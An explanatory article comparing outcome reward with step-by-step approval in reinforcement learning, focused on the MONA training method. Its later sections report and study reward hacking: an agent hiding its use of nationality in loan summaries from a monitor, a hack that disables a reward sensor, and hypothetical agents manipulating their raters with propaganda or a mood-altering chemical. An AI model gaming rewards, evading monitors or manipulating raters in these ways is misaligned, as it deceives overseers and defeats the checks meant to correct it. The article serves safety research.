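# Whether a rater's foresight can replace reward from outcomes

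## Outcome reward, step approval and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. The agent receives a number, the reward, after its actions, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. In a task with many steps, developers can use outcome reward, which they compute from what happened after the agent acted, or step approval, in which a rater scores each step for its expected usefulness without seeing how the task turned out. The rater may be a person, a team, a model, or a person with tools.

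Outcome reward suits games such as Go, where the rules determine who has won. It is less reliable when a result can look good without being good, so AI safety researchers have proposed step approval for such cases. Step approval works only to the extent that a rater's foresight can replace the result.

### A task with two decisions

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual vocabulary. The environment is what the agent acts on. A state is the situation at a given moment, and an action is a decision the agent can take in that state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in every state. An episode is one run through the task from start to end.

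In a simple example task, the agent makes at most two decisions. It first chooses between "safe" and "odd". "Safe" gives a reward of 6 and ends the episode. "Odd" gives no reward and leads to a second state, where the agent chooses between "follow-up", with a reward of 10, and "ordinary", with a reward of 2. Either choice then ends the episode.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Many RL problems multiply later rewards by a discount γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With a discount of 0.9, the reward of 10 that comes one step after "odd" counts as 9, but with a discount of 0.5 it counts as 5, which makes "safe" the better choice. The task here has a discount of 1, so a reward counts in full whenever it arrives, and the best policy is to choose "odd" and then "follow-up".

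Action value, or Q, is the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following a stated policy, called the continuation policy. "Odd" is worth 10 if the agent goes on to "follow-up", 2 if it goes on to "ordinary", and 6, the same as "safe", if it tosses a coin between them. So "odd" has no definite value until someone specifies the continuation policy. Q* is the action value when the agent continues in the best possible way, and for "odd" it is 10.

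### How a late payoff reaches an early step

The agent has to learn these numbers from a payoff it sees at the end, by working out which of its earlier steps deserve the credit or the blame. Marvin Minsky posed this credit assignment problem in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues describe it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They note that in most decision problems feedback is late and noisy and gives little information about causes, which makes it hard to tell a lucky result from a well-judged one. In their example, an agent has two actions in every state and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a certain square, but the first action alone decides whether it gets there. The later actions in a successful run are closer to the reward but have no effect on whether the agent earns it.

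Ordinary RL, which maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode, deals with the problem by passing rewards backwards. One common method keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. Whenever the agent takes an action, the method replaces the estimate for that action with the reward that came directly after it, plus the highest estimate in the state the agent has now reached. (Practical systems move the estimate only part of the way, and usually have a neural network in place of the table.) Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the agent plays four episodes:

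1. The agent plays "safe" and receives 6. The estimate for "safe" becomes 6.
2. It plays "odd" and then "ordinary". "Odd" paid nothing and the estimates in the second state are still 0, so "odd" stays at 0. "Ordinary" rises to 2.
3. It plays "odd" and then "follow-up". "Odd" now leads to a state whose best estimate is 2, so "odd" rises to 2. "Follow-up" rises to 10.
4. It plays "odd" again. The best estimate in the second state is now 10, so "odd" rises to 10 and overtakes "safe".

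Nobody had to know in advance that "odd" was a good move. The payoff of 10 was credited first to the step that directly produced it, and on the next visit to the step before that. In a longer task, earlier steps would get credit in the same way.

An agent learning from outcome reward can find the 10, but only if it happens to try both steps. After the first episode, an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would have kept playing "safe" indefinitely. The agent has to play "odd" while "odd" looks worse, and "follow-up" before it has any evidence for it. If it chooses at random in both states, it will play the pair in one episode out of four. If it prefers "safe" and "ordinary" and departs from its preference in only one choice out of a hundred, it will play the pair about once in 10,000 episodes.

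### Step approval and myopic optimisation

Under step approval, the rater assigns credit before the outcome is known. Suppose the rater in the two-step task sees no use in "follow-up" and would play "ordinary" in the second state. This rater expects "odd" to lead to a payoff of 2, so they score it 2 and score "safe" 6. Training on these scores teaches the agent to choose "safe", which earns 6 when 10 was available. The score of 2 is still the correct action value of "odd" for anyone who would play "ordinary" next.

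For this to happen, the training algorithm must also refrain from doing any credit assignment of its own. Myopic optimisation is training in which each step is adjusted only by its own score, with no later reward flowing back to it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set the two objectives side by side. In each state, ordinary RL looks for the action that maximises

r(now) + the expected sum of γr(next step) + γ²r(the step after) + …

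and myopic optimisation keeps only the term r(now). That is the same as setting the discount to 0. Two discounts are then in play, and it is easy to confuse them. The rater, in judging what a step is worth, counts later payoffs in full, at a discount of 1. The algorithm that learns from the rater's scores gives later scores no weight at all.

An agent can learn long plans in this way. Had the rater known about "follow-up", "odd" would have scored 10, and the agent would have learned to play it even though no reward from the second state flowed back to the first. In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah use "foresight-via-reward" for the part of an agent's long-range behaviour that comes from the rater's judgement, and "foresight-via-optimization" for the part that comes from the algorithm passing rewards backward. They regard the second as the normal source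 of most of RL's power. Myopic optimisation with step approval keeps only foresight-via-reward.

Scoring individual steps does not make training myopic. In process supervision, which developers have applied to mathematical reasoning, a rater or a model also scores each step. But Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the algorithm then maximises the sum of those scores over the episode, the agent still gains from an early step that leads to a high score later. Developers partly decide what counts as one step. In the paper, a step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from the environment that it could take into account, so a single turn of a dialogue might be one step.

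### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea of step approval goes back to *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014) on the website Arbital. Christiano imagined an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh usually doesn't need to rate anything, because Arthur works from a prediction. The hypothetical Hugh can also have much more help than the real one, such as a very long time to think about a small decision, or powerful computers and many assistants.

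Christiano also considered what the ratings should measure. Suppose Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to the best action and a 0 to everything else, Arthur will drive across, because that is very probably the best action. Christiano suggested that Hugh either withhold high ratings from risky behaviour, or give a very bad rating for crossing when the bridge will collapse and only a small penalty for too much caution. A useful rating therefore has to reflect how much is at stake, as the 6 and the 2 do in the two-step task, as well as which action is best.

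He acknowledged that an approval-directed chess player makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be good moves, and that its decisions can be no better than the weaker of Arthur and Hugh could make. One of the three main worries he listed at the end was whether such an agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer. He was "cautiously optimistic" about this.

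Christiano's essay describes how an agent might choose its actions. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a method for training an agent, developed by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They present it as a way to formalise a target much like Christiano's and test it in experiments. They also acknowledge earlier findings that people who give feedback to learning agents often build foresight into it already. In MONA, the score for a step is the sum of the immediate reward from the environment and an approval term, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's future prospects. The agent maximises this score one step at a time.

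In the two-step task, "safe" has an immediate reward of 6 and needs no approval for the future. "Odd" has an immediate reward of 0 and an approval of 2. If training puts the agent in the second state, it can learn "follow-up" there from the immediate payoff of 10. But the total for "odd" stays at 2, because only the rater can raise it.

The rater may not raise it just because the 10 has turned up. Approval in MONA can come from human scores, a model, a prediction market or a whole research project, but it must not depend on observing what the action led to. This is stricter than Christiano's essay, which listed the benefit of hindsight among the resources an overseer might use. A follow-up paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), leaves open how far approval can depend on outcomes before the method becomes ordinary RL again.

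The reason for accepting such restrictions is safety. An agent that learns from the rewards of a whole episode is rewarded for any early step that raises a later reward, which can include misleading the people who will give it. If later rewards never count towards the present step, training gives the agent no incentive to set them up, even when nobody would have noticed the manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this protection is partial, because the agent still has an incentive to make its present step look good to the rater and might pursue a longer scheme for reasons that come from outside this part of its training. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and meant it for much more capable ones.

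### Three claims about the rater's foresight

The gap between 6 and 10 can support different conclusions about step approval. One is that step approval and payoffs are equivalent signals. On this view, the gap comes from this particular rater, and a better one would close it. A rater who foresaw "follow-up" would rate "odd" at 10, and step approval would then teach the same policy as the payoffs. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for ideal approval.

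Farquhar, Lindner and Shah expect that an agent could do things its overseer could not, by working at a speed and scale beyond any human or by finding a new strategy and explaining why it would work. If they are right, the agent is limited by what the rater can recognise as good, which may be much more than the rater could have devised. The competing claim, that the rater's ability to plan limits the agent, has some support from Christiano's remark about the lesser of two abilities and from the agent that never learns "odd".

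A further claim is that plans better than any human's require reward from actual outcomes. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and only later understood how strong it was. Farquhar and colleagues themselves think such a move would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to reach with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised the humans who would have had to approve it.

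## When step approval and outcome reward favour the same policy

In the two-step task, a rater who did not know about "follow-up" left the agent with 6 when 10 was available. Farquhar and colleagues prove in an appendix to the MONA paper that a rater with perfect foresight would leave no such gap in any task. Conversely, ordinary RL can reproduce whatever step approval teaches, if the reward is constructed suitably. Both results concern the best policy under a signal. They don't show how fast an agent would find that policy, or who would have to know what beforehand.

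### Ideal approval

Farquhar and colleagues call MONA's approval term ideal when it equals the reward the agent can expect from the next state onwards under an optimal policy. An action's full score, which is the immediate reward plus the approval term, then equals Q*. According to their theorem, an agent that takes the highest-scoring action in every state follows an optimal policy for the whole task.

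In a task with a last step, the proof can work backwards from that step. The score there is just the immediate reward, so the highest-scoring action is the best one. One step earlier, the score is the immediate reward plus the most that the last step can yield. The agent will collect that amount on average because it already chooses the best action at the last step, so its highest-scoring action gives the highest total. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Farquhar and colleagues reach the conclusion more directly from the Bellman equation, a standard result in RL, in which the Q* of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted Q* of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

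For the two-step task, ideal approval gives "odd" a score of 0 + 10 and "safe" a score of 6 + 0. In the second state, "follow-up" scores 10 and "ordinary" scores 2. An agent that maximises only the current step's score plays "odd" and then "follow-up".

Farquhar and colleagues describe the theorem as an "existence proof" that MONA can find an optimal policy for any task if the feedback is good enough. This condition is very demanding, because anyone who could give ideal approval could also do the task perfectly by taking whichever action they scored highest, though they might be too slow for this to be practical. The agent needs a little less than ideal approval, since only the order of the scores affects its choice, and any score above 6 for "odd" would do. If the approval reflects a decent policy instead of the best one, the policy improvement theorem still guarantees that the agent does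 at least as well as that policy.

Approval is "ideal" here relative to the reward the developers specified, which may not be what they want. In one of the MONA experiments, a language model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code and is rewarded when the code passes those tests. Ordinary RL taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Ideal approval would rate such tests highly because they lead to more reward. MONA's safety benefit therefore depends on a rater who judges by what the developers wanted, and whose scores differ from Q* wherever the specified reward is wrong.

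### Turning approval back into reward

The converse begins with the scores. Let M(s, a) be the score a rater gives to action a in state s, for whatever reason. If s′ is the state that follows, we can define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and is 0 if the episode has ended. M is then the Q* of this reward. To check this, add the discounted best score in the next state back to R. The result is M(s, a), so M satisfies the Bellman equation for R. In a task that is sure to end, or with a discount below 1, Q* is the only function that does.

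Suppose the rater in the two-step task gives "odd" a 2, but recognises that "follow-up" is worth 10 once the agent has reached the second state. With a discount of 1, the constructed reward for "odd" is 2 − 10 = −8. The other three actions end the episode, so their rewards equal their scores, which are 6 for "safe", 10 for "follow-up" and 2 for "ordinary". Under ordinary RL, the total reward is then 6 for "safe" and −8 + 10 = 2 for "odd" followed by "follow-up". The agent therefore learns to choose "safe", as it did from the rater's scores.

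The penalty of 8 is the difference between the value the rater expected from "odd" and the value they saw in it afterwards. A rater with perfect foresight would score "odd" at 10, so its constructed reward would be 10 − 10 = 0 and the formula would recover the original rewards. A rater who still saw no value in "follow-up" in the second state and scored it 0 would also be consistent. The constructed reward for "odd" would again be 0, but "follow-up" would earn no reward in the corresponding task.

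An equivalent reward therefore always exists, but it can make the rater's mistakes part of the goal. Someone who wanted the agent to earn the largest payoff would not deduct 8 points for completing the first half of the plan that earns it.

The constructed reward may depend on the action itself, whereas developers usually intend a reward to be for reaching a state or an outcome. Suppose there were two ways of playing "odd" with identical consequences, and the rater scored one at 10 and the other at 3. The constructed rewards would be 0 and −7, but a reward that depends only on results would be the same for both.

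The equivalence alone does not show that myopic optimisation is no safer than ordinary RL, though critics have used it to argue this. They reason that if every approval function has a matching reward, the dangers of maximising reward should carry over. But a matching reward can also be constructed for random scores, and we would have no reason to expect an agent trained on those to pursue power or anything else. A sound argument has to consider how the rater arrives at the scores. The critics' case is stronger when the scores accurately predict results, because the constructed reward is then close to an ordinary outcome reward. A rater would also need to give such scores to train a very capable agent.

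### Prediction, speed and exploration

Even when step approval and outcome reward have the same best policy, they can require very different work from the people who provide them. If an agent emails a potential customer, a developer using outcome reward can wait to see whether an order arrives. A rater giving step approval has to judge the email, and every other step, without knowing what the customer will do.

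Once the rater has made these predictions, though, the credit assignment is done. Converting the scores into a reward for ordinary RL would undo it, because the algorithm would have to relearn from experience the scores the developer started with. A myopic learner can fit a model to the scores as fixed targets, as in supervised learning, whereas the targets in ordinary RL move as the estimates for later states improve, which is why the estimate for "odd" went from 0 to 2 to 10.

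The conversion can also be impractical because it requires the highest score in the next state, which means finding the best action there. This is easy with two actions but very hard when each action is a page of text.

Good approval greatly reduces the exploration the agent needs. An agent that learns from payoffs and departs from "safe" and "ordinary" in one choice out of a hundred finds the payoff of 10 about once in 10,000 episodes. With ideal approval, the same agent tries "odd" after about 100 episodes, receives an approval score of 10 and plays "odd" from then on. It needs about another 100 episodes to try "follow-up".

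Ratings can also remove the effect of luck. If "odd" led to a payoff of 10 half the time and to nothing otherwise, an agent learning from payoffs would need many episodes to learn that the average is 5. A rater who knows the probabilities can give a rating of 5 at once. The constructed reward has a similar effect, because it subtracts 5 for "odd" when the agent is lucky and adds 5 when it is unlucky, so the total is always 5. But more episodes will not correct a rater who is wrong about the probabilities, whereas they will bring an average of payoffs closer to the true value.

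### Potential-based reward shaping

Farquhar and colleagues call approval a kind of reward shaping, in which developers add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. A careless extra reward can change what the agent learns. If a robot gains a point for each step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points for ever by walking to and fro. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known reward-shaping bugs to extra rewards that do not come from a potential.

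A potential Φ assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With a discount of 1, the agent gains a state's potential, Φ, on entering the state and loses the same amount on leaving. If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start) on every route, so they cannot change which route is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this theorem to cover every change to a reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

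The guarantee holds even for a bad potential. Suppose the potential comes from the rater who would play "ordinary" in the second state, and who values the start at 6 and the second state at 2. The shaped rewards are 0 for "safe", −4 for "odd", 8 for "follow-up" and 0 for "ordinary". "Odd" and "follow-up" add up to 4, so ordinary RL still finds the best plan. A myopic learner compares 0 with −4 and plays "safe". Approval in MONA therefore lacks the protection that Ng and colleagues proved for shaping. Their proof assumes an algorithm that adds up rewards over the episode, so that a later reward can cancel an early mistake.

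With the correct potential of 10 in both states, the shaped rewards become −4 for "safe", 0 for "odd", 0 for "follow-up" and −8 for "ordinary". The best action in each state gets 0, and any other action gets minus the total reward the agent loses by choosing it over the best one. Myopic optimisation and ordinary RL both choose "odd".

### Human feedback as an advantage

These last four numbers are advantages. An action's advantage is its action value minus the value of the state, which is the expected return from following the policy from that state. Several researchers have argued that people's feedback resembles an advantage more than a reward.

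*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) models feedback as an advantage relative to the agent's current policy. People tend to praise an action that improves on what the agent has been doing and to criticise one that is worse. Suppose the agent has been playing "odd" and "ordinary", for a return of 2. Choosing "safe" then has an advantage of 4 and earns praise. Once the agent always plays "safe", the same choice has an advantage of 0. The paper's algorithm, COACH, updates the policy directly from the human's feedback, whereas similar algorithms use their own estimate of the advantage.

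A later variant, E-COACH, also applies each piece of feedback to earlier actions. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that it converges under this kind of feedback. The proof relies on a policy's own actions having an average advantage of zero. Later feedback therefore adds nothing, on average, to an earlier step's credit, so passing it back makes little difference. This holds only while the trainer keeps adjusting to the agent's current policy.

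*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers training from comparisons, where a person picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour. Developers usually assume that people compare the rewards collected within each stretch. In one of the paper's examples, every step has a reward of −1 and both stretches take two steps, so they tie at −2. But one stretch is the best possible behaviour, while the other leaves the agent 4 worse off than it could have been, and Knox and colleagues expect people to prefer the best one. If they are right, a model trained on such comparisons learns the optimal advantage, which is the advantage when the agent continues in the best possible way.

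Developers have trained systems such as ChatGPT on human preferences as though each reply were a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the learned scores are rewards, since a conversation has many turns. If the scores are optimal advantages, the discount factor does not affect the best policy, and this kind of training would already be close to myopic optimisation with step approval. The paper's experiments do not test whether people judge by optimal advantage, because Knox and colleagues generated the preferences by computer from their own model. They rely on their earlier work for the claim about people.

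Learned advantages also cause problems if developers use them as rewards. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a model might learn every advantage with the same constant added. Suppose it scores everything in the two-step task 5 too low. "Odd" gets −5 and "safe" gets −9, so a myopic learner still chooses correctly. Ordinary RL adds −5 for "odd" to −5 for "follow-up", which makes −10, so it prefers "safe", which ends the episode sooner. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared ordinary RL on the learned scores with taking the highest-scoring action. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the difference was in the direction they had predicted, based on whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop. They recommend taking the highest-scoring action, which is also simpler.

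The same numbers can thus teach different things to different algorithms. The table shows the agent's first choice in the two-step task.

| Signal | "safe" | "odd" | "follow-up" | "ordinary" | Ordinary RL | Myopic optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 6 | 0 | 10 | 2 | "odd" | "safe" |
| Ideal approval (Q*) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 2 | "odd" | "odd" |
| Rater who scores "odd" at 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 | "odd" | "safe" |
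| Reward constructed from that rater's scores | 6 | −8 | 10 | 2 | "safe" | "safe" |
| Shaping with a poor potential | 0 | −4 | 8 | 0 | "odd" | "safe" |
| Optimal advantage | −4 | 0 | 0 | −8 | "odd" | "odd" |

With ideal approval as the reward, ordinary RL makes the right choice here partly by luck. If "follow-up" gave a reward of only 4, "safe" would be the best choice. But "odd" and "follow-up" would each have a Q* of 4, and ordinary RL would add them up to 8 and choose "odd". *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that action values can fail as rewards in this way, and notes that using them as rewards is common in training language models. Advantages, even those of a poor policy, don't cause this problem under ordinary RL. Their sum over an episode is, on average, the agent's total reward minus the total the poor policy would have received, so maximising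 the sum also maximises the agent's reward.

### How much data each signal needs

Jia and colleagues' main result concerns the common belief that learning from a single outcome is much harder than learning from feedback on every step. They compare a learner that sees the true reward for each step with one that sees only the total. In the two-step task, the first would see a 0 and then a 10, and the second would see only a 10. Both signals are outcome reward, and neither includes a rater's prediction that "odd" is worth 10, so the result does not directly compare outcome reward with step approval.

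In their setting, the learner has a fixed set of episodes that another policy produced. It fits a model of the reward for each step, so that the modelled rewards add up to the observed totals, and passes the result to a standard algorithm. The data may contain too little information about the policy the learner wants to evaluate. Suppose the data come from an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the actions don't affect which state comes next. A policy with one fixed choice per step takes each of its actions only twice as often as the coin-tosser, but it produces its complete sequence of 20 actions about a million times as often.

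Earlier analyses suggested that a learner with only totals would have to pay for the larger ratio. Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller one is enough. With n episodes of H steps, the error in estimating a policy's return is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) √(C/n),

apart from a logarithmic factor, where C is the largest ratio for any single state and action. A model could in principle match the totals while being too high on early steps and too low on later ones. However, many different beginnings and endings meet in the same state. If the errors varied much from one beginning to another, they could not cancel against all the endings, and the totals would reveal them.

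Jia and colleagues conclude that if step-level feedback does better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms in use and not a basic shortage of information. This holds only if the data cover the relevant actions, the learner's family of reward models contains the true one, and different histories lead to the same state. The last condition fails for a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because the state is the whole text so far and each text has only one history. They acknowledge that the smaller ratio then becomes essentially as large as the one for complete episodes. The result is therefore much less reassuring for long reasoning in text than for a robot or a board game.

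Later work shows that learning from totals can require many more episodes than learning from a reward at each step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that the number of episodes needed grows with the fourth power of H for a learner that sees only totals, and with the third power for one that sees every reward. They prove that no algorithm learning from totals can avoid the fourth power in the worst case. If a task becomes twice as long, reaching the same accuracy takes about 16 times as many episodes with totals and about 8 times as many with every reward. The gap can be far larger when the agent collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals in a broad class of tasks. But they also construct a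 two-step task in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a separate reward for each step, the number of episodes grows only with the square of the number of features.

Ren and Xie find a similar barrier in tasks where the reward is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. A learner that sees only the final result may need on the order of 2^H episodes for a task of H steps, or about a billion for 30 steps, because a 0 does not show which step failed. Many long tasks are at least partly like this, since one mistake can spoil the result. A rater who can recognise a correct step could save the agent much of the trial and error in such tasks.

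## What separates foresight from observed outcomes

A rater who scores a step can predict how the task will go, ask someone better informed, run a simulation, or wait for the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA's ban on using observed consequences rules out several existing ways of scoring steps automatically. They also treat dependence on outcomes as a matter of degree. Some kinds of prediction affect the agent in much the same way as an observed result.

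### What the agent gains by influencing

The ban on observed outcomes limits which parts of the future the agent can be rewarded for changing. Farquhar and colleagues analyse this with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from an action to the states it affects, and from those states to the rewards. An agent has a control incentive over something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action in training.

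In ordinary RL, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the episode. All the rewards from then on count towards the action, so the agent gains by influencing any of those states and rewards. A MONA agent's action also affects what happens later, but later rewards don't count towards it. The agent gains only by influencing the state its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval for that action.

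Suppose that "odd" in the two-step task disables the sensor that measures the payoff, and that "follow-up" earns 10 only because the sensor is off. This would be a reward hack, a way of earning a high reward that the developers would not want if they understood it. Ordinary RL would still credit "odd" with the 10, but under MONA a rater who saw no use in disabling the sensor would give "odd" a low score.

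The theorem depends on there being no arrow from later states to the approval. If the rater looks at a later state before scoring, the diagram gains that arrow, and the agent benefits from influencing what the rater will see. The theorem also does not limit what the rater predicts. A rater who forecasts a payoff of 10 and asks nothing further will score "odd" at 10, even though nobody has observed the outcome.

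Farquhar and colleagues also point out that an agent might take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step scores well for other reasons, and then exploit the position it has reached. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the difference on invented loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarised each application, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on that summary. The developers did not want nationality to affect the decision, so a second model, the monitor, read each summary and deducted points if it mentioned or alluded to nationality.

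The data were designed so that using nationality would increase reward. The rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but it matched the permitted financial information (whether income exceeded expenses) in only 70% of cases. That decision earned 1, and any other earned −1. An agent that used only the permitted information could therefore average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

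Ordinary RL and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for the decision also counted towards the summary. The average reward rose above 0.4 with ordinary RL and settled at about 0.4 with MONA, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either case. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application, and the same decision still earned the reward. The ordinary RL agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

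The monitor's penalty probably didn't teach the agent to hide its use of nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned points. Ordinary RL still produced an agent that used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The experiment is better evidence about myopic optimisation than about foresight, because scoring the summaries involved very little foresight. The monitor never judged whether a summary would help anyone make a good decision. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA agent's summaries were useful at all. Lindner explained that the applications were short, with perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat whatever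 seemed relevant. He would expect worse results with long applications and short summaries, and in that case he would add a rater to judge whether the summary contained the relevant information.

Filan also wondered why the MONA agent had not learned to exploit traces of nationality that a summary might contain by chance when it made the decision. MONA does not discourage this, since the decision is a single step with its own reward. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model not capable enough, and thought the agent might learn to do this with stronger training.

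The researchers then gave each summary to a frozen model, which training does not change, let that model make the loan decision, and used the result as approval. Unlike the monitor's score, this score reflects whether a summary leads to decisions that earn the reward. The agent also gains nothing from cooperating with its own later step, because another model makes the decision. But the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again.

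Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether the original hack had needed two cooperating steps at all. They gave a frozen model the summaries written by the agent trained with ordinary RL. Early in training, the frozen model earned almost as much reward from them as the agent did, so the hack worked with little cooperation. By the end, it earned only about half as much, because the agent had become better at using its own summaries. A frozen model in the rater's place can therefore reward the simpler version of the hack, but would not fully reward the later one.

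### Six grades of outcome dependence

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They expect approval that depends more on observed outcomes to bring higher measured rewards, some of which may come from hacks.

1. The rater predicts how they would finish the task themselves. A step earns approval only if it would help this rater reach the goal, so the rater who would play "ordinary" gives "odd" a 2. No plan that the rater could not complete earns a reward. The agent's remaining incentive is to make its present step look useful.
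2. The rater predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does. Judging a plan is often easier than devising it or carrying it out, so this can reward plans beyond the rater's own ability. A rater who would never have thought of "follow-up" could give "odd" a 10 after the agent had explained the idea. Farquhar and colleagues think this will often be the best choice, but they acknowledge that letting the agent explain itself gives it more scope to mislead the rater within a single step.
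3. The rater hands the prediction to a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. This can reward plans that only the predictor understands. The agent now gains from anything that raises the predictor's forecast, including a hack that the predictor has noticed but has no reason to report.
4. The rater finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in the real environment, and uses the reward they obtain. A step can now earn approval for consequences that the rater did not foresee. The agent gains by nudging the rater into completing a hack without realising it, as it did with the frozen model in the loan task. It gains nothing from hacks that the rater would almost never complete.
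5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. Any plan that works there can earn approval, whether or not anyone understands it. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary RL. With an imperfect one, the agent at least gains nothing from features of the real world that the simulator lacks. Developers could just as well use ordinary RL in the simulator.
6. The rater plays out the real episode, observes the final reward and does the calculation that ordinary RL would have done. This can reward every plan that ordinary RL can reward, and all the incentives return.

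The list is only roughly ordered, because its entries vary both who continues the task and whether anyone sees the consequences. A rater who continues the task in a simulator sees real payoffs but still chooses "ordinary", having never thought of "follow-up", so "odd" still gets a 2. The simulation would correct a false belief about the payoff from "ordinary", but it would not suggest the missing plan. A market whose traders knew about "follow-up" could raise the score to 10, bringing back the incentive before anyone had observed an outcome. Farquhar and colleagues leave it to future work to measure which grade gives the best balance in realistic tasks.

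Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and critic of myopic training, has discussed another arrangement, which he calls semi-myopia. The rater waits until the episode is over and then scores each step based on everything that happened, while the algorithm still adjusts each step only by its own score. This is almost ordinary RL, because the rater sees the real consequences of the agent's behaviour, but the rater's judgement divides up the credit instead of a formula.

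Waiting for outcomes gives the rater much better evidence. They can judge a speech by the audience's reaction as well as by the draft. If an agent changes its plan as soon as someone pays closer attention, the rater can also go back and mark down the original plan. But if the agent's steps together convince the rater that a bad result is excellent, the rater will approve of all the steps that led to it, and training will reinforce them much as ordinary RL would after a high final reward. Myopic optimisation does not prevent this, because the rater has done the credit assignment in place of the algorithm.

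Semi-myopia still has some advantages over an automatic reward. The rater can object to a step regardless of what it led to. They can also stop the episode and give their scores before the agent has time to complete a manipulation, although they need some idea of how long a manipulation would take.

Step length has a similar effect to the choice of grade. Lindner told Filan that developers might let a research agent work for an hour and then ask whether its approach was good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the final result. The rater would see everything that happened within the hour, and the agent would gain by influencing any of it. Lindner would make steps as long as possible, provided the model could not, within one step, cause a catastrophe or set up a plan people could not recover from.

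### When a prediction acts like an outcome

Ngo has also argued that an agent can manipulate a rater who only makes predictions. In his 2020 example, which Filan put to Lindner, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and a rater scores each paragraph as it appears. The developers hope that each paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone, but the agent plans a bestseller full of pro-AI propaganda. The rater has to imagine the rest of the book to score the opening paragraph. The imagined propaganda may persuade them, or they may notice only that the book would sell. Either way, they score the opening paragraph highly, and training reinforces the planning behind it.

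Lindner accepted that an agent of this kind could earn the highest possible approval, but he thought training was unlikely to produce one. In his view, the argument starts with an agent that is already making long-term plans against the rater. An agent without such plans would have to develop them through changes that each raised its score at the time. He expected the early steps of a hack to look strange for the task, so a rater would score them below ordinary work even without knowing what was wrong.

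Filan replied with a story in which every small change does raise the score. An AI that makes chemicals finds one that leaves the rater slightly woozy and content. The rater predicts that they will approve of the result, takes this as a good sign and approves now. Each slightly stronger version then earns a slightly higher score. Filan admitted that the story was unrealistic and might need a rater who reasons foolishly. Lindner did not dispute the logic, and described the outcome reward as "leaking" into the approval. He later suggested that a rater who saw a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it would be more suspicious than one who had already taken it. Foresight has an advantage over hindsight here because the rater can evaluate the plan before it affects their judgement.

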